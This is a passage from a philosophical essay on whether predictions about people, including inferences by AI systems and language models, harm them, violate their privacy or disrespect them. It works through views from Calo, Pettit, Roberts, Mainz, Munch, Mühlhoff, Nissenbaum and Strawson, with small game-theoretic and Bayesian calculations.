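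On a desire-based account, an unused prediction harms someone only if they mind that others can predict them on that subject. Basing a rule on this kind of harm would be awkward, because a company could reduce the harm by persuading people not to care.

Some philosophers hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. If privacy is one of these, any loss of it makes a person's life somewhat worse. But people dispute whether inferring something about a person reduces their privacy at all, and anyone who doubts that being watched unknowingly is bad for people will also doubt that privacy is good in this way.

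The comparative account also fails to count some harms that several parties cause together. Suppose a dozen firms have all predicted the customer's resignation. If any one of them had held back, the other eleven predictions would still exist, so on this account none of the firms has made her worse off, even if she would be better off had no one predicted it. The same reasoning would excuse each of two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment. Most people conclude from the assassin case that the account needs repair, so "our competitors do it too" is a poor defense for a company.

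### Whether being known is a loss

Pressly's own explanation of the harm doesn't depend on what the person wants. Suppose you have a secret interest in graffiti art, and a bored hacker on the other side of the world sees everything you type but never does anything with it. Pressly argues that who we are depends partly on how others see us. While nobody knows about your interest, you might still become someone who loves graffiti or someone who doesn't. Once the hacker knows, you can no longer be someone who was never interested, at least in her eyes. In Pressly's view, she has robbed you of that possibility.

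This argument seems to suit prediction well, since a prediction is often about what someone has yet to become. But it applies to inaccurate predictions as well as accurate ones. Pressly says that the hacker pins you down as a graffiti lover even if you detest graffiti. A false belief therefore removes possibilities just as a true one does, and it is arguably worse for a stranger to fix you as someone you are not.

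The argument also applies to too many cases. A passenger who notices the title of your book makes you slightly more definite in the same way, and few people would call that a harm. Pressly concedes at the end that separating "being known" from "without my permission" may not make sense. If permission is what matters, the hacker has wronged you by acting without it but may not have harmed you.

### Calo's two kinds of privacy harm

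The legal scholar Ryan Calo, in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011), concludes that a Peeping Tom whom nobody discovers does no privacy harm. Calo sorts nearly all privacy harms into two categories. Subjective harm is the perception of unwanted observation, such as the anxiety of people who believe, even mistakenly, that someone is watching them. Objective harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person. Calo compares the two to assault and battery, which in American law are the apprehension of unwanted contact and the contact itself.

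Calo's "observation" includes inference, so a prediction can in principle cause either subjective or objective harm. A prediction the person doesn't know about causes no subjective harm. Calo proposes estimating subjective harm by multiplying how much people mind the observation they perceive by the extent of that observation, so the result is zero for someone who perceives none, however much she would have minded.

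An unused prediction may still cause what Calo calls objective harm, where "objective" means only that the event takes place outside the victim's mind. Calo counts the formation of a negative opinion as an objective harm, as when someone thinks less of a neighbor because of gossip. An engineer could read a prediction that a man will leave his wife, think less of him, and treat him exactly as she would have anyway. By Calo's definition she has harmed him, though she wouldn't have if the prediction hadn't lowered her opinion of him. But if he never meets her, it is hard to see why her opinion would make his life worse.

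Calo knows that most people have the opposite intuition about the Peeping Tom, and suggests that they are confusing the victim's point of view with their own. Because they know she is being watched, they feel the embarrassment she would feel if she knew. To remove this effect, Calo imagines an inventor whose telescope shows the private lives of beings on a distant planet. The inventor sees as much as the Peeping Tom but can never affect them, and Calo's intuition is that this is nothing to worry about.

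The telescope case differs from the Peeping Tom case in several ways. People may sympathize less with aliens. The inventor also can't do anything to the beings she watches, whereas the man at the window could do a great deal to the woman inside, even if he never does. Calo thinks the man bothers us because someone might discover the watching or he might misuse what he sees. But Calo considers this only a risk of privacy harm, which is not itself a privacy harm, just as the chance of a burn is not a burn. Another interpretation is that the man already has power over the woman, and that this is objectionable even if he never uses it.

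### When only a machine holds the prediction

If a computer makes a prediction and no human reads it, there may be no watcher. Posner defended large-scale surveillance of Americans on similar grounds in the *Washington Post* in December 2005. "Machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy," he wrote, because a computer is not a sentient being.

American courts have reasoned similarly. *Computer Processing and the Law* (2009) quotes a federal appeals court's remark that a computer scanning millions of emails for pornography or viruses doesn't invade anyone's privacy interest in the emails' content. Calo cites Supreme Court rulings that a police dog's sniff for drugs isn't a search, because the dog reacts only to something illegal and no officer sees inside the container until it reacts.

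Posner added that computers protect privacy because they sift the data, so intelligence officers never read most of it. That is true compared with officers reading everything, but not compared with the government not collecting the data at all.

Daniel Solove replied the same day, in a post now on the TeachPrivacy site, that by Posner's logic the government could put cameras in people's homes as long as only computers processed the footage. He objected that Posner had ignored the power this would give the government, the potential for abuse, and the effect on people's speech. He also accused Posner of inconsistency, citing a 2004 ruling in which Posner wrote that disclosing medical records would invade patients' privacy even if nobody could identify the patients. But that ruling is compatible with the op-ed, since people were going to read those records. Of Solove's three concerns, only the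 one about power still applies to a mere prediction.

Calo replies to Posner with cases in which people suffer even though no human sees their information. When someone emails a Gmail user offering to sell a bicycle, Google's software might scan the message and show the recipient ads for other bicycles. Or the police might scan a psychologist's notes, promising that no officer will read them, and automatically ticket every patient who mentions smoking marijuana. In both cases the machine acts on what it finds, so they show that machines can cause privacy harm without a human observer, but not that a prediction causes harm when nothing is done with it.

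Information held by a computer is easier to act on now than it was in 2005. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself* (2005), though critical of Posner, agreed that computers can't really do anything by themselves. AI agents can now send emails and place orders without a person approving each step, so the program that makes a prediction may also be the one that acts on it. Predictions are also easier for people to use. The searches Posner described picked out names, addresses and phone numbers for an officer to look into, while a language model can write in plain English what a man is likely to do about his marriage.

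Still, a program that makes a prediction and leaves it in a file isn't watching anyone the way the judge is. If the harm lies in how another person sees you, as Pressly thinks, a program without a point of view can't cause it. Of the accounts on which undetected watching is harmful, the desire-based one extends most easily to machines, but only for people who object to machines, as well as other people, knowing about them. The owner of the server, however, has the power to use the prediction, as the judge does.

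### Power that nobody uses

Republicanism in political philosophy is a tradition centered on freedom from masters, and is unrelated to the American party. Philip Pettit called its conception of freedom "anti-power" in 1996 and renamed it "non-domination" in 1997. A person is dominated when someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, whether or not that power is used. The classic example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave still isn't free, because everything he does depends on the master's continued goodwill.

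Pettit holds that people can interfere with a choice by removing an option, making it more burdensome or misrepresenting it. In his view, they don't dominate the person choosing if that person controls the interference. If Smith wants to quit smoking and tells his friends to take away any cigarette they see in his mouth, they aren't dominating him when they do.

The legal scholar Andrew Roberts (2015), in *A republican account of the value of privacy*, applies this idea to people who have lost privacy without knowing it and without suffering any interference. Liberals usually say that privacy matters because it protects autonomy, since people choose differently when they know others are watching. That can't explain why it is bad to watch people who never find out. Roberts argues that it is bad because the watcher has gained a power over them.

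*Privacy in the republic* (2019), the thesis in which Roberts develops this account, describes a database that large British construction companies kept of 3,200 workers they considered troublemakers. A bricklayer on the list who never applied to those companies would not have lost a job because of it. On Roberts's account he would still have been less free, because people he had no influence over could shut him out of work whenever they chose.

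Someone who can predict a person accurately may have a similar power. The game of matching pennies shows how large it is. Two players each lay down a coin at the same time, heads or tails up. If the coins match, the predictor wins one unit from the other player, and if they differ, the predictor pays her one unit. A predictor who is right with probability $p$ gains, on average,

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

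units per round. That is nothing at 50% accuracy, 0.2 at 60% and 0.8 at 90%.

Some of the gain may not depend on knowing the person. If 60% of people play heads, a predictor who has never met his opponent can play heads every time and expect to win 0.2 units a round. If studying her past games makes him right 75% of the time, he can expect to win 0.5. Her history therefore adds 0.3 units a round, twice the 0.15 improvement in his accuracy.

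Suppose he studies her games, makes his predictions and never plays. This is mere prediction, and she loses nothing. But he could start taking half a unit a round from her whenever he liked, and she might never work out why she kept losing. On the republican account, this ability is objectionable even if he never uses it.

She can protect herself by flipping her coin instead of choosing a side. Nobody can then guess right more than half the time on average, however much they know about her, and the predictor's average gain falls to zero. She gives up nothing by flipping because she doesn't care which side comes up. Suppose instead that she earns a bonus of $b$ units whenever she plays heads. Against a perfect predictor, she gets $b - 1$ per round by always playing heads and an average of $b/2$ by flipping. If the bonus is more than 2 units, she does better to play heads and lose to the predictor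 every time. Most people care a great deal about where they work and whom they marry, so randomizing is a poor defense for their most important choices.

Prediction doesn't always give one person power over another. If both players win a unit when the coins match and both lose one when they differ, the predictor's accuracy benefits them equally. Similarly, when a barista starts a regular's usual order, both benefit if the prediction is right. An accurate prediction gives the predictor power over someone only if he can act on it and could come to want something she doesn't.

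### Whether the power or its use is the problem

Everyone holds unused power over other people. A neighbor could burn your house down, and a friend who knows your secrets could ruin you. If unused power is enough for domination, almost everyone dominates everyone they know. Republican political theorists answer that power counts as domination only if it is unchecked. The neighbor would go to prison if he burned your house down, so your safety doesn't depend on his goodwill alone.

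The answer works less well for the friend, because little besides friendship stops people from repeating secrets. Roberts accepts that even someone who overhears what is in another person's browsing history gains dominating power over that person. But friends usually know each other's secrets, so the power is mutual. Customers don't have similar power over a company that predicts a million of them.

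The use of predictions is also harder to restrain than most uses of power, because laws and social pressure work best against acts that people can see. A tenant can't see that her landlord asked for $100 more because software predicted that she wouldn't haggle, so even a law against using predictions this way may do little to stop it.

Another objection is that what matters to people is how likely the power is to be used. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have defended accounts of freedom based on the probability of interference. Suppose the predictor in matching pennies is right 90% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that he ever plays. The other player's expected loss is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008 units per round. On this view, that expected loss is the whole problem, and there is no problem if the predictor is certain never to play.

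Republicans reply that the 1% is up to the predictor. Suppose two firms have made the same prediction about a customer and will never use it. One has encrypted the file and destroyed the key. The other could open the file tomorrow, but its directors are too scrupulous. If the second firm makes the customer less free than the first does, then the power to use a prediction matters apart from the probability of its use; otherwise, only the probability matters.

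The example of the kindly master makes it hard to say that there is no difference. But a master can control almost everything the slave does, and the law supports him, whereas a firm that can predict when a customer will quit her job has a small advantage in a few dealings with her. Most unused predictions give the predictor far less power than the master has. The comparison fits better when the predictor is her employer or her government.

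The customer could be less free without her life going worse. Roberts's thesis explains the harm of domination partly by its effects on people who realize they are vulnerable, such as uncertainty and low spirits. Someone who never finds out about a prediction has none of these. She is still subject to an inequality of power, but this harms her only if freedom is good for people whether or not they notice losing it. If it isn't, she may have a complaint about the inequality itself, but not that it harms her.

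If power is the problem, making predictions less accurate is a crude solution. Cutting accuracy from 90% to 70% halves the predictor's gain in matching pennies, from 0.8 to 0.4 units a round, but it also halves the shared gain in the cooperative version. Giving people control over predictions about them avoids that loss. If an assistant predicts its user only when she asks, and nobody else can consult it, it doesn't dominate her any more than Smith's friends dominate him.

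Refusing to make predictions may not prevent harm either. *how to be free when the state is watching* (2025) argues that a state capable of mass surveillance can dominate its citizens even if it never carries any out. By the same reasoning, a company that could predict its users dominates them before it has predicted anyone. Training its chatbot to refuse to make predictions would not make users freer if the company can reverse the training whenever it likes.

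## Whether inferring a private fact is the same as taking it

A prediction that leaves someone no worse off might still breach a right, most obviously the right to privacy. If a stranger reads your medical file without permission, most people would say he has violated your privacy, even if he tells nobody and you never find out. Suppose instead that he correctly infers your illness from things you have said in public. Philosophers disagree about whether he has wronged you. Most inferences by AI systems resemble the second case, because the system starts from data that its operator may legitimately use (or thinks it may) and infers something the person never disclosed.

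### Clues that people leave in public

In 2014 Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity in the UK and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user if one of them seemed to be having a hard time. Samaritans didn't tell the people it scanned or ask for their consent. The charity said that because the tweets were public, "user privacy is not an issue". Within days critics petitioned against Radar, saying it breached people's privacy, and Samaritans took it offline permanently nine days after the launch.

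Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, trace the charity's reasoning to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In 1975 Thomson argued that people waive their right to privacy over whatever they make public, even by accident, as when someone absent-mindedly leaves a photograph where visitors can hardly avoid seeing it. By the same logic, they waive it over anything others can infer from the photograph. Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody can waive a right without meaning to. Leaving your keys in your car doesn't give a passer-by permission to drive it away. They conclude that the right to privacy still covers a fact if the person didn't realize others could infer it from what she published, and would have wanted to keep it private.

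Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress who hides a rare genetic disorder. She posts her DNA online to encourage donations to medical research, without knowing that a specialist could find the disorder in it. A researcher called Brian does, and he tells the newspapers. Most people would agree that Brian wrongs Annabel, but he publishes the fact as well as inferring it. In a second version, Annabel never posts her DNA, but Sherlock Holmes meets her at a party and deduces the illness from the stories she tells. Rumbold and Wilson accept that Holmes infringes her right to privacy just by trying to work it out, even if he keeps the answer to himself. If they are right, prediction alone can wrong someone.

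This could make ordinary thinking an offense, so they limit the right in several ways. If a friend says he spent the summer training as a chef, and you can tell from one mouthful of his coq au vin that he didn't, you can't help drawing that conclusion and have no duty to avoid it. The right doesn't cover judgments of character, such as whether someone is wise. It applies only where you have reason to think the person wants to keep the fact private. Even then, other considerations can justify an infringement, as when a detective looks into a suspect's life. Under these limits, a program may search tweets for signs of flu, which few people hide, but not for signs of suicidal thoughts.

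These rules would be hard to apply in software that makes predictions about millions of people, because people hide different things. Rumbold and Wilson mention an Orthodox Jewish woman who regards a photo of her uncovered hair as private, which a neighbor in an English village might never guess. A system could learn enough about each person to tell which facts she is hiding, but then it would already have inferred something private about her. A fixed list of sensitive subjects avoids this problem, but it misses people whose secrets are unusual.

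### X-rays and algorithms

Rumbold and Wilson rely heavily on intuitions about what counts as waiving a right. Munch argues by comparison instead in his doctoral dissertation, *Don't Look* (2021). Suppose one man X-rays a woman's briefcase to see what is in it, and another predicts the contents from facts about her that anyone can observe. Munch's symmetry thesis is that inferring a private fact can violate privacy just as looking it up can, if the evidence is about equally strong. Anyone who condemns the first man but excuses the second therefore needs a reason for treating them differently, though the thesis doesn't imply that either man acts wrongly.

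One possible reason is that the two men have different kinds of evidence. Individualized evidence, such as an X-ray image or an eyewitness report, comes from the particular case. Statistical evidence comes from how often something is true of a group the case belongs to. Courts treat the two differently. In a standard example, a bus damages Smith's car, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in the city. A civil claim usually has to be shown only to be more likely true than not, so it seems Smith should win. But in the Massachusetts case behind the example, the trial court didn't let the jury hear the claim. *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* argues that such refusals are justified because bare statistics leave open a possibility of innocence that the state may not ignore.

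The difference isn't necessarily one of strength. Evidence changes the odds of a claim according to the rule

$$\text{odds afterwards} = \text{odds beforehand} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Munch imagines a man in his bathroom. In one case someone watches him through a hidden camera, with steam blurring the picture. In the other, someone uses an algorithm to predict what he is doing from mundane facts about him. Each method supports its conclusion with a probability of about 0.85. If the chance that he was showering was 50% to begin with, both methods have a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7.

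On one popular account, camera footage differs from a forecast because it is sensitive, meaning that the evidence would have been different if the fact had been different. If the man had been shaving, the camera would probably have shown it, but a forecast from his habits would have been the same. Likewise, if another company's bus had hit Smith's car, Blue Bus would still have run 80% of the buses.

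Munch doubts that this difference matters for privacy, because the reasons for valuing privacy apply to both kinds of evidence. One reason is protection from people who would misuse what they learn. A bigot can harass a man he believes is gay without evidence that would satisfy a court. Another reason is people's interest in how their acquaintances see them. A neighbor who is 85% sure of something may see you much as he would if he were certain. Munch calls what people lose in such cases "credal privacy", which concerns others' degrees of confidence as well as their outright beliefs.

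Still, the hidden camera feels worse than the algorithm. Munch is willing to grant this, but attributes the difference to the fact that the camera produces an image. Suppose a program used the same mundane facts, together with lawfully obtained footage, to generate a realistic video of the man in his bathroom. That seems about as bad as the camera, although the video is based on statistical evidence. Conversely, a magazine that describes a celebrity on the toilet exposes him less than one that prints a photograph of it, even if the journalist wrote the description from that photograph.

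Ownership might distinguish the X-ray from the forecast better than sensitivity does. Thomson thought that people who violate privacy typically use something without its owner's permission. The man with the X-ray machine uses the woman's briefcase, while the forecaster uses nothing of hers. But ownership doesn't explain every violation, since a stranger who reads your medical file violates your privacy even if a hospital owns the file.

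The symmetry thesis fits traits better than future choices. A choice that someone hasn't made yet isn't a secret, so predicting it can't be another way of learning a secret. Any privacy complaint would have to be about what the forecast reveals about the person now.

In the dissertation, Munch argues that some violations are wrong because they risk uncovering information that someone could abuse. On that view, an inference could be wrong when someone makes it, even if nobody goes on to use or abuse it, but not if abuse was never a real possibility.

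### The Inference Principle

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite position, the Inference Principle, which holds that whoever obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating a right to privacy. In one example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without knowing that this means his kidneys have failed. Tom infers the kidney failure, which Smith would have preferred to hide. In another, Jones tells his neighbor Tim, a data scientist, about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data and discovers that people with that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. He then uses the model to infer the politics of Jones, who wants them kept secret and doesn't know that they can be inferred from his truck. According to Mainz, neither Tom nor Tim has violated anyone's right to privacy.

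The principle is modeled on Robert Nozick's theory of economic justice, which holds that a distribution of wealth is just if it arose from a just starting point through just steps. In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each freely pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, and nobody can complain that he ends up rich. Mainz similarly finds it hard to see where a wrong could have occurred if Tim obtained each piece of information honestly and reasoned correctly.

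Mainz also argues from the innocence of thought. Someone with racist thoughts violates no rights until he acts on them, and Thomson held that nobody violates a man's right to privacy by "simply knowing something about him". If so, a violation must lie in how a person came to know the fact, and Tom came to know it by thinking. (Some philosophers hold that a belief can itself wrong someone, but Mainz takes the standard view to be that it can't violate a right.)

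Mainz disagrees with Rumbold and Wilson, arguing that people can waive rights by accident. On some accounts consent is an act of communication, so you have consented if your words conveyed consent, whatever you meant by them. Mainz adds that Rumbold and Wilson's view creates absurd duties. If Tim already knows what the truck reveals and can't help drawing the conclusion, he would have to look away when Jones drives home and put his fingers in his ears when Jones describes the engine. If he doesn't reason well enough to draw it, he would have to stay away from logic courses.

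Rumbold and Wilson could answer that a duty lapses when it becomes too burdensome. Mainz thinks this is hard to reconcile with a right important enough to cover inferences. But Rumbold and Wilson say that other considerations can often override the right, so they can accept that Tim has a weak duty.

The principle doesn't protect companies that draw inferences from illegitimately obtained data. If Tom had asked about the dialysis to trick Smith into revealing his kidney failure, Mainz would be prepared to say that Tom got the information by deception, in which case the principle wouldn't apply. Mainz also concedes that organizations obtain much real-world personal data illegitimately, so a company that wants to rely on the principle has to show where its data came from.

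The deeper problem with the comparison to Nozick is that under his theory an outcome is just only if every step toward it was just, and the two sides disagree about whether inference is a just step. Someone can buy a ladder honestly and still do wrong by climbing it to look through a bedroom window. Mainz also plays down the unequal distribution of personal information because one person's knowledge doesn't leave less for anyone else. But when Tim learns Jones's secret, Jones loses it, even though a second curious neighbor can still learn it too.

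Mainz also supports the principle by saying that information is "closed under entailment", so that waiving your right over some facts waives it over whatever follows from them. This fits the dialysis case, where the conclusion must be true if the premises are. *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, by Munch and Mainz, points out that the car someone owns doesn't entail how they vote, since the owner may be one of the exceptions. Most inferences AI systems make about people are like this one, so the argument from entailment covers few of them even if it works.

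### Whether a computation is a thought

The argument from the innocence of thought is much weaker when a machine does the inferring. Thoughts often come to people without their choosing, and a society that policed them would be intolerable. Neither point helps Tim, who collected the data, trained the model and asked it about Jones. He could have stopped at any stage, and he only has to refrain from running the program on his neighbor, not avoid logic courses or cover his ears.

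Mainz, by contrast, argues that even people who believe thoughts can violate rights should conclude that Tim violated none, because the computer made the inference and Tim only read the result, perhaps without knowing how the computer reached it. But a man who X-rays a briefcase doesn't need to understand X-rays to be responsible for looking inside. And if Tim's computation isn't a thought, the immunity that thoughts have doesn't cover it, so Mainz has to rely on the comparison with Nozick.

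Language models are a harder case. When GPT-4 placed a Reddit commenter in Melbourne because he mentioned a hook turn, the researchers had asked it where he lived. But a model may also infer a writer's location without being asked, since the location helps it predict what he will write next. That is closer to tasting the coq au vin than to interrogating Annabel. The model has no control over whether it makes the inference, but its developers may be able to train it differently. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, any duty would therefore fall on the developers, and would lapse if meeting it were unreasonably burdensome. A user who asks the model whether a particular colleague is gay doesn't have that excuse, because he could simply not ask.

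### When other people supply the evidence

Jones at least told Tim about the truck himself. Mainz also considers a woman who has no Facebook account. Facebook infers her politics from her friends' openly stated views, since friends tend to agree. She has disclosed nothing, so it is hard to say that she waived any right. Mainz answers that everyone makes inferences like this. If you meet a woman's outspoken friends, you can guess how she votes, and few people would accuse you of violating her rights. Mainz allows that Facebook may act wrongly in how it uses the inference, or in how it learned who her friends are, since users who import their phone contacts hand over other people's details without asking them.

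The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff thinks such cases call for a new protection, which he calls predictive privacy. In a post titled *New article in Big Data & Society (open access)*, Mühlhoff (2023) says that someone violates a person's predictive privacy by using data from many other people to predict personal information about her without her knowledge or against her will.

Suppose a platform has 10 million users, and 5% of them state their politics on their profiles. The company can train a model on those 500,000 people and use it to infer the politics of the other 9.5 million. Individual consent protects almost nobody, because the model hardly changes if one of the 500,000 withdraws her data, and the company can still apply it to anyone who refuses to reveal her politics. Anonymizing the training data doesn't help either, because the model only needs to learn which kinds of people hold which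 views. Mühlhoff wants the law to protect predictive privacy collectively and to restrict "prediction power", platforms' advantage over the rest of society.

The model still needs some information about the person it is applied to, such as her Likes or purchases, so she keeps some control if she can withhold it. Her friends may reveal it anyway, as the Twitter study of friends' posts suggests. A more serious difficulty is that relying on other people's data doesn't make a prediction morally wrong, since every medical prognosis relies on data from other patients. The patient knows about the prognosis and agrees to it, so what seems objectionable is predicting something about a person without her knowledge or consent. She can't easily prevent this because the prediction relies on other people's data.

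Mühlhoff's definition, as worded in the post, covers predictions that nobody uses. An earlier version counted only predictions that led to decisions affecting someone's well-being or freedom, and left open whether a prediction with no consequences could be a violation.

If consent can't protect people, perhaps those who share data should share less to protect others. Munch and Mainz consider Peter, who announces on social media that a genetic test found he is predisposed to heart disease. His identical twin, Carl, has the same predisposition and had carefully kept it secret. Munch and Mainz don't decide between the brothers, but they argue that the case doesn't generalize. They hold that a right is justified only if the people it binds can in principle find out the facts that determine their duties. Peter knows he has an identical twin, but a woman who posts a selfie can't know which traits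 it will help some future model detect, or in whom. Any duty therefore falls more plausibly on the people who build and run the models.

The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone makes a similar complaint about laws that expect individuals to protect themselves by opting out or deleting their records. He argues in *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* (2026) that an inference can harm someone who has disclosed nothing new, for instance by helping a stalker who doesn't know her current address. But he doesn't think stored information is harmful in itself, so his argument gives little support for objecting to prediction alone.

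### Whether AI can infer everything from everything

Some privacy scholars have concluded that AI can infer "everything from everything", and that the law therefore can no longer usefully distinguish sensitive data from ordinary data. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) think that this greatly overestimates what AI can infer. They accuse many developers of "conceptual overfitting", which means forcing a complex concept onto data that have little to do with it, because the data are easy to get.

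Engelmann and Nissenbaum describe a study in which researchers paid online workers to complete a depression questionnaire and share their social media photos, then trained a model to pick out the "depressed" workers by the colors in the pictures. A doctor diagnosing depression would use interviews, a medical history and physical examinations as well as a questionnaire. In another of their examples, a model inferred how someone was moving from a phone's motion sensor, then inferred an emotion from the movement, so any mistake in the first inference carried over into the second. They also ask what a score of 72% for guessing political orientation from faces establishes, since nobody can say how high a score has to be before such a model "works".

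Their skepticism fits much of the evidence on how predictable people are, but a model can intrude on someone's privacy without a good theory of what it is predicting. The regression on Facebook Likes had no theory of sexual orientation, yet the men it scored highest were far more likely than average to be gay. The criticism also does not apply well to language models that reason from relevant clues, as Holmes did. For example, a hook turn is good evidence that someone is in Melbourne.

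Engelmann and Nissenbaum don't want the law to rely on types of data alone, either. They recommend theories such as contextual integrity, which Nissenbaum developed. According to this theory, a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on what the information is, whom it concerns, who sends and receives it, and on what terms. A patient loses no privacy by telling her doctor that she is pregnant, but the doctor would violate her privacy by telling the patient's employer. The theory extends naturally to inference. A doctor who infers a pregnancy from a patient's symptoms is doing her job, but few customers expect a supermarket to infer one from their shopping, as some American retailers have tried to do for advertising.

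Contextual integrity gives less guidance where norms are unsettled. People have had centuries to work out what doctors may ask and repeat, but only a few years to decide what a chatbot may infer from their messages. The companies that run chatbots can also shape those expectations through their own practices. It is also unclear whether a prediction involves a flow of information. If a program infers something about a person and nobody reads the result, one could say either that the company has received the information or that nobody has.

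### When greater accuracy makes an inference worse

Greater accuracy matters most on Munch's view. A guess that is barely better than chance is nothing like an X-ray, but the comparison becomes closer as the evidence gets stronger. The strength of the evidence must be measured by how much it adds to the baseline. If a guess only repeats the baseline, its evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, however often the guess is right. In the Facebook example, the ratio for the highest-scoring men was about 15, although most of them were straight.

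Rumbold and Wilson say little about accuracy, but their cases suggest a threshold. Everyone who infers a secret in these cases gets it right, and a wild guess would presumably take nothing from Annabel. Once Holmes has good reason to believe that she is ill, becoming a little more certain hardly adds to the wrong, and it matters more that he knows she is hiding the illness.

Mainz argues that it makes "no principled difference" that Facebook's inferences are sometimes more accurate than those people make about each other, and that even a perfect inference from legitimate data violates no right to privacy. Mühlhoff also gives accuracy little weight, but because he thinks a false prediction can violate predictive privacy as readily as a true one, so a less accurate model might do just as much wrong and also mislabel more people.

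Under the theory of contextual integrity, accuracy can be good or bad depending on who makes the inference and why. A pregnant woman wants her doctor's conclusions to be as accurate as possible, but may want her employer not to know she is pregnant. A general cap on accuracy would hinder the doctor as much as the employer, so the theory supports limits on who may infer what, and for which purposes.

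## Whether predicting people fails to respect them

Martin tells his friend Ruth that he has given up drinking for good. He has said this four times before and relapsed each time. Ruth says she is glad, but privately puts the chance of a relapse within a year at 80%. She tells nobody and treats Martin exactly as she would have without the forecast. Martin told her everything she based it on, so under the Inference Principle she hasn't violated his privacy. Many people in Martin's position would still be hurt to learn of the forecast. If the hurt is justified, the fault must lie in how Ruth thinks about Martin, and a company that forecasts its customers' behavior might have the same fault.

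### Participant and objective attitudes

Discussions of this question usually start with the distinction that the philosopher P. F. Strawson drew in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) between the participant attitude and the objective attitude. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he slipped or meant it, but you will resent him far more if he meant it. Strawson calls feelings such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness "reactive attitudes" because they are reactions to the goodwill or ill will that others show us. You take the participant attitude toward someone when you are open to having such feelings about him. If you take the objective attitude, you see him as someone to manage, treat or train, as adults often see a very young child. You can still feel fear, pity and even some kinds of love for him, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson says that you can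 negotiate with someone you see this way, but you can't reason with him.

Working out a man's odds of relapse from his record seems to involve what Strawson calls the objective attitude, which he didn't think was always a fault. He says we can take it toward normal adults too, to escape the strain of being involved with them, to help with policy, or out of curiosity, though we can't keep it up for long. He adds that objectivity and involvement don't altogether exclude each other. Ruth can estimate the odds one evening and quarrel with Martin about his drinking the next day. She would fail him if, because of the odds, she stopped expecting anything of him and merely handled him. But that would almost certainly change how she treated him, so she would no longer be merely predicting.

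### Beliefs that wrong

Some philosophers think a belief can wrong someone by itself. Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, describe a recovering alcoholic, sober for eight months, who goes to a reception where another guest spills wine on his sleeve. At home his wife smells the wine, and he can see in her eyes that she thinks he has been drinking. Basu and Schroeder think that if she apologized for not asking him first, or for letting her suspicion show, but still believed he had been drinking, neither apology would satisfy him. They take this as evidence that the belief itself wrongs him.

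They also hold that a belief can't wrong anyone if it meets every standard of evidence that knowledge requires. To fit the two claims together, they argue that moral stakes raise the standard, so the wife needs stronger evidence to conclude that her husband is drinking than to conclude something trivial about him. A simple model, which is not their own, shows how this could work. Let $c$ be the cost of believing something false about a person, and $b$ the cost of failing to believe it when it is true. Believing it at probability $p$ is worth the risk only if $pb > (1-p)c$, which means

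$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If Ruth is wondering whether Martin has gone back to biting his nails, the two possible mistakes may be about equally bad, so she can conclude that he has if it's more than 50% likely. If wrongly writing him off as a drinker would be 19 times as bad as failing to foresee a relapse, she needs to be more than 95% sure before concluding that he will relapse, so 80% isn't enough.

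Ruth hasn't concluded that, however. She has only given it a probability, as forecasting software often does. In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre use this difference between believing something and assigning it a probability to argue against Basu and Schroeder. They change the example so that the wife doesn't believe her husband has been drinking, but her confidence that he has jumps from 10% to 80%. He would have much the same complaint as before, yet the evidence may justify the jump. Going from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 4 to 1 takes evidence that is 36 times as probable if he has been drinking as if he hasn't. The smell of wine could be evidence that strong if he hardly ever comes home smelling of it sober. Raising the standard for belief doesn't resolve this conflict, because she can assign a probability of 80% without believing he has been drinking.

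Schroeder's later paper, *When Beliefs Wrong* (2018), gives a better idea of how a belief could wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. He argues that relationships consist partly of what people believe about each other, so a wife who suspects her innocent husband of cheating has damaged the marriage even if she hides her suspicion perfectly. But he argues that a belief wrongs someone only if it is false and diminishes them. If a young married woman really is applying for a job because of its maternity benefits, a manager doesn't wrong her by believing it.

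On this view, the more accurate the predictions are, the fewer people are wronged by those who believe them. Suppose a program labels people as future drinkers, without giving probabilities, and its users believe the labels. If 80% of the labels are correct, the users wrong 20 of every 100 people labeled, and if 95% are correct, they wrong 5. Oddly, the view also implies that whether a belief about a person's future wrongs him today can depend on what he does next year.

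In *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, Marušić and White (2018) argue that even a true belief can wrong someone, depending on how we reach it. They discuss a scene from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley* in which Marge finds her missing fiancé's ring in Ripley's room and shows it to the fiancé's father, who dismisses her suspicion of Ripley as female intuition. They think the father wrongs Marge by taking the objective attitude toward her, explaining her suspicion away when he should have answered it.

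Marušić and White's other main example is close to Martin's case. A partner who has betrayed your trust promises not to do it again. You could believe them, distrust them, or predict from their character and circumstances a 60% chance that they will keep the promise. If you make the prediction, Marušić and White say, there is "no room to believe them". Ruth seems to have done this to Martin by treating his promise as one more fact about him.

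But Marušić and White don't say that every failure to believe someone is a wrong. They think we may take people at their word unless we have special reasons for doubt, and four relapses are a special reason. Ruth can also take Martin's word that he means his promise and still doubt that he will manage to keep it, as Martin may himself.

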